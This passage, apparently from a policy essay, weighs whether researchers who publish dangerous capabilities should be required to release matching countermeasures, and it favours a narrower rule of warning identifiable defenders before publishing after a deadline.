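A general rule is attractive because researchers are poor judges of their own work. They benefit from publishing, bear little of the harm and may underestimate how fast attackers learn. A rule would also protect careful teams from losing credit to rivals who publish without a countermeasure. The potential benefit is large, since a 90-day head start cuts exposure by 87% in the original model. Even if the rule produced many weak countermeasures, a few as good as the DNA screening patches might justify the extra work.

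The main argument against requiring matching countermeasures is that the right decision depends on facts that differ from one capability to the next. Commey compared restricted access, a defender-first window and two kinds of open-weight release, and found that each was best under some assumptions. The results depended heavily on the range of values he allowed. A single rule for every field would therefore sometimes lead to the wrong decision, and the mistake would be most serious where no affordable countermeasure exists, as with master-keyed locks.

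Evidence from comparable mandates doesn't settle whether a published countermeasure protects more than it reveals. Studies of conference requirements measure what authors wrote, not whether anyone was safer. The European and Californian detector laws have applied for only a few months. US rules on dangerous biology mostly control which experiments receive funding, so they provide little evidence about countermeasures published with the results.

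The case against a strict rule is stronger than the case for it, because the rule helps only if the countermeasure works and people adopt it quickly, and a requirement can't guarantee either. A narrower rule has a much better argument behind it. Where a few identifiable defenders can fix most of the problem, researchers should warn them first and publish after a deadline, with or without a countermeasure.
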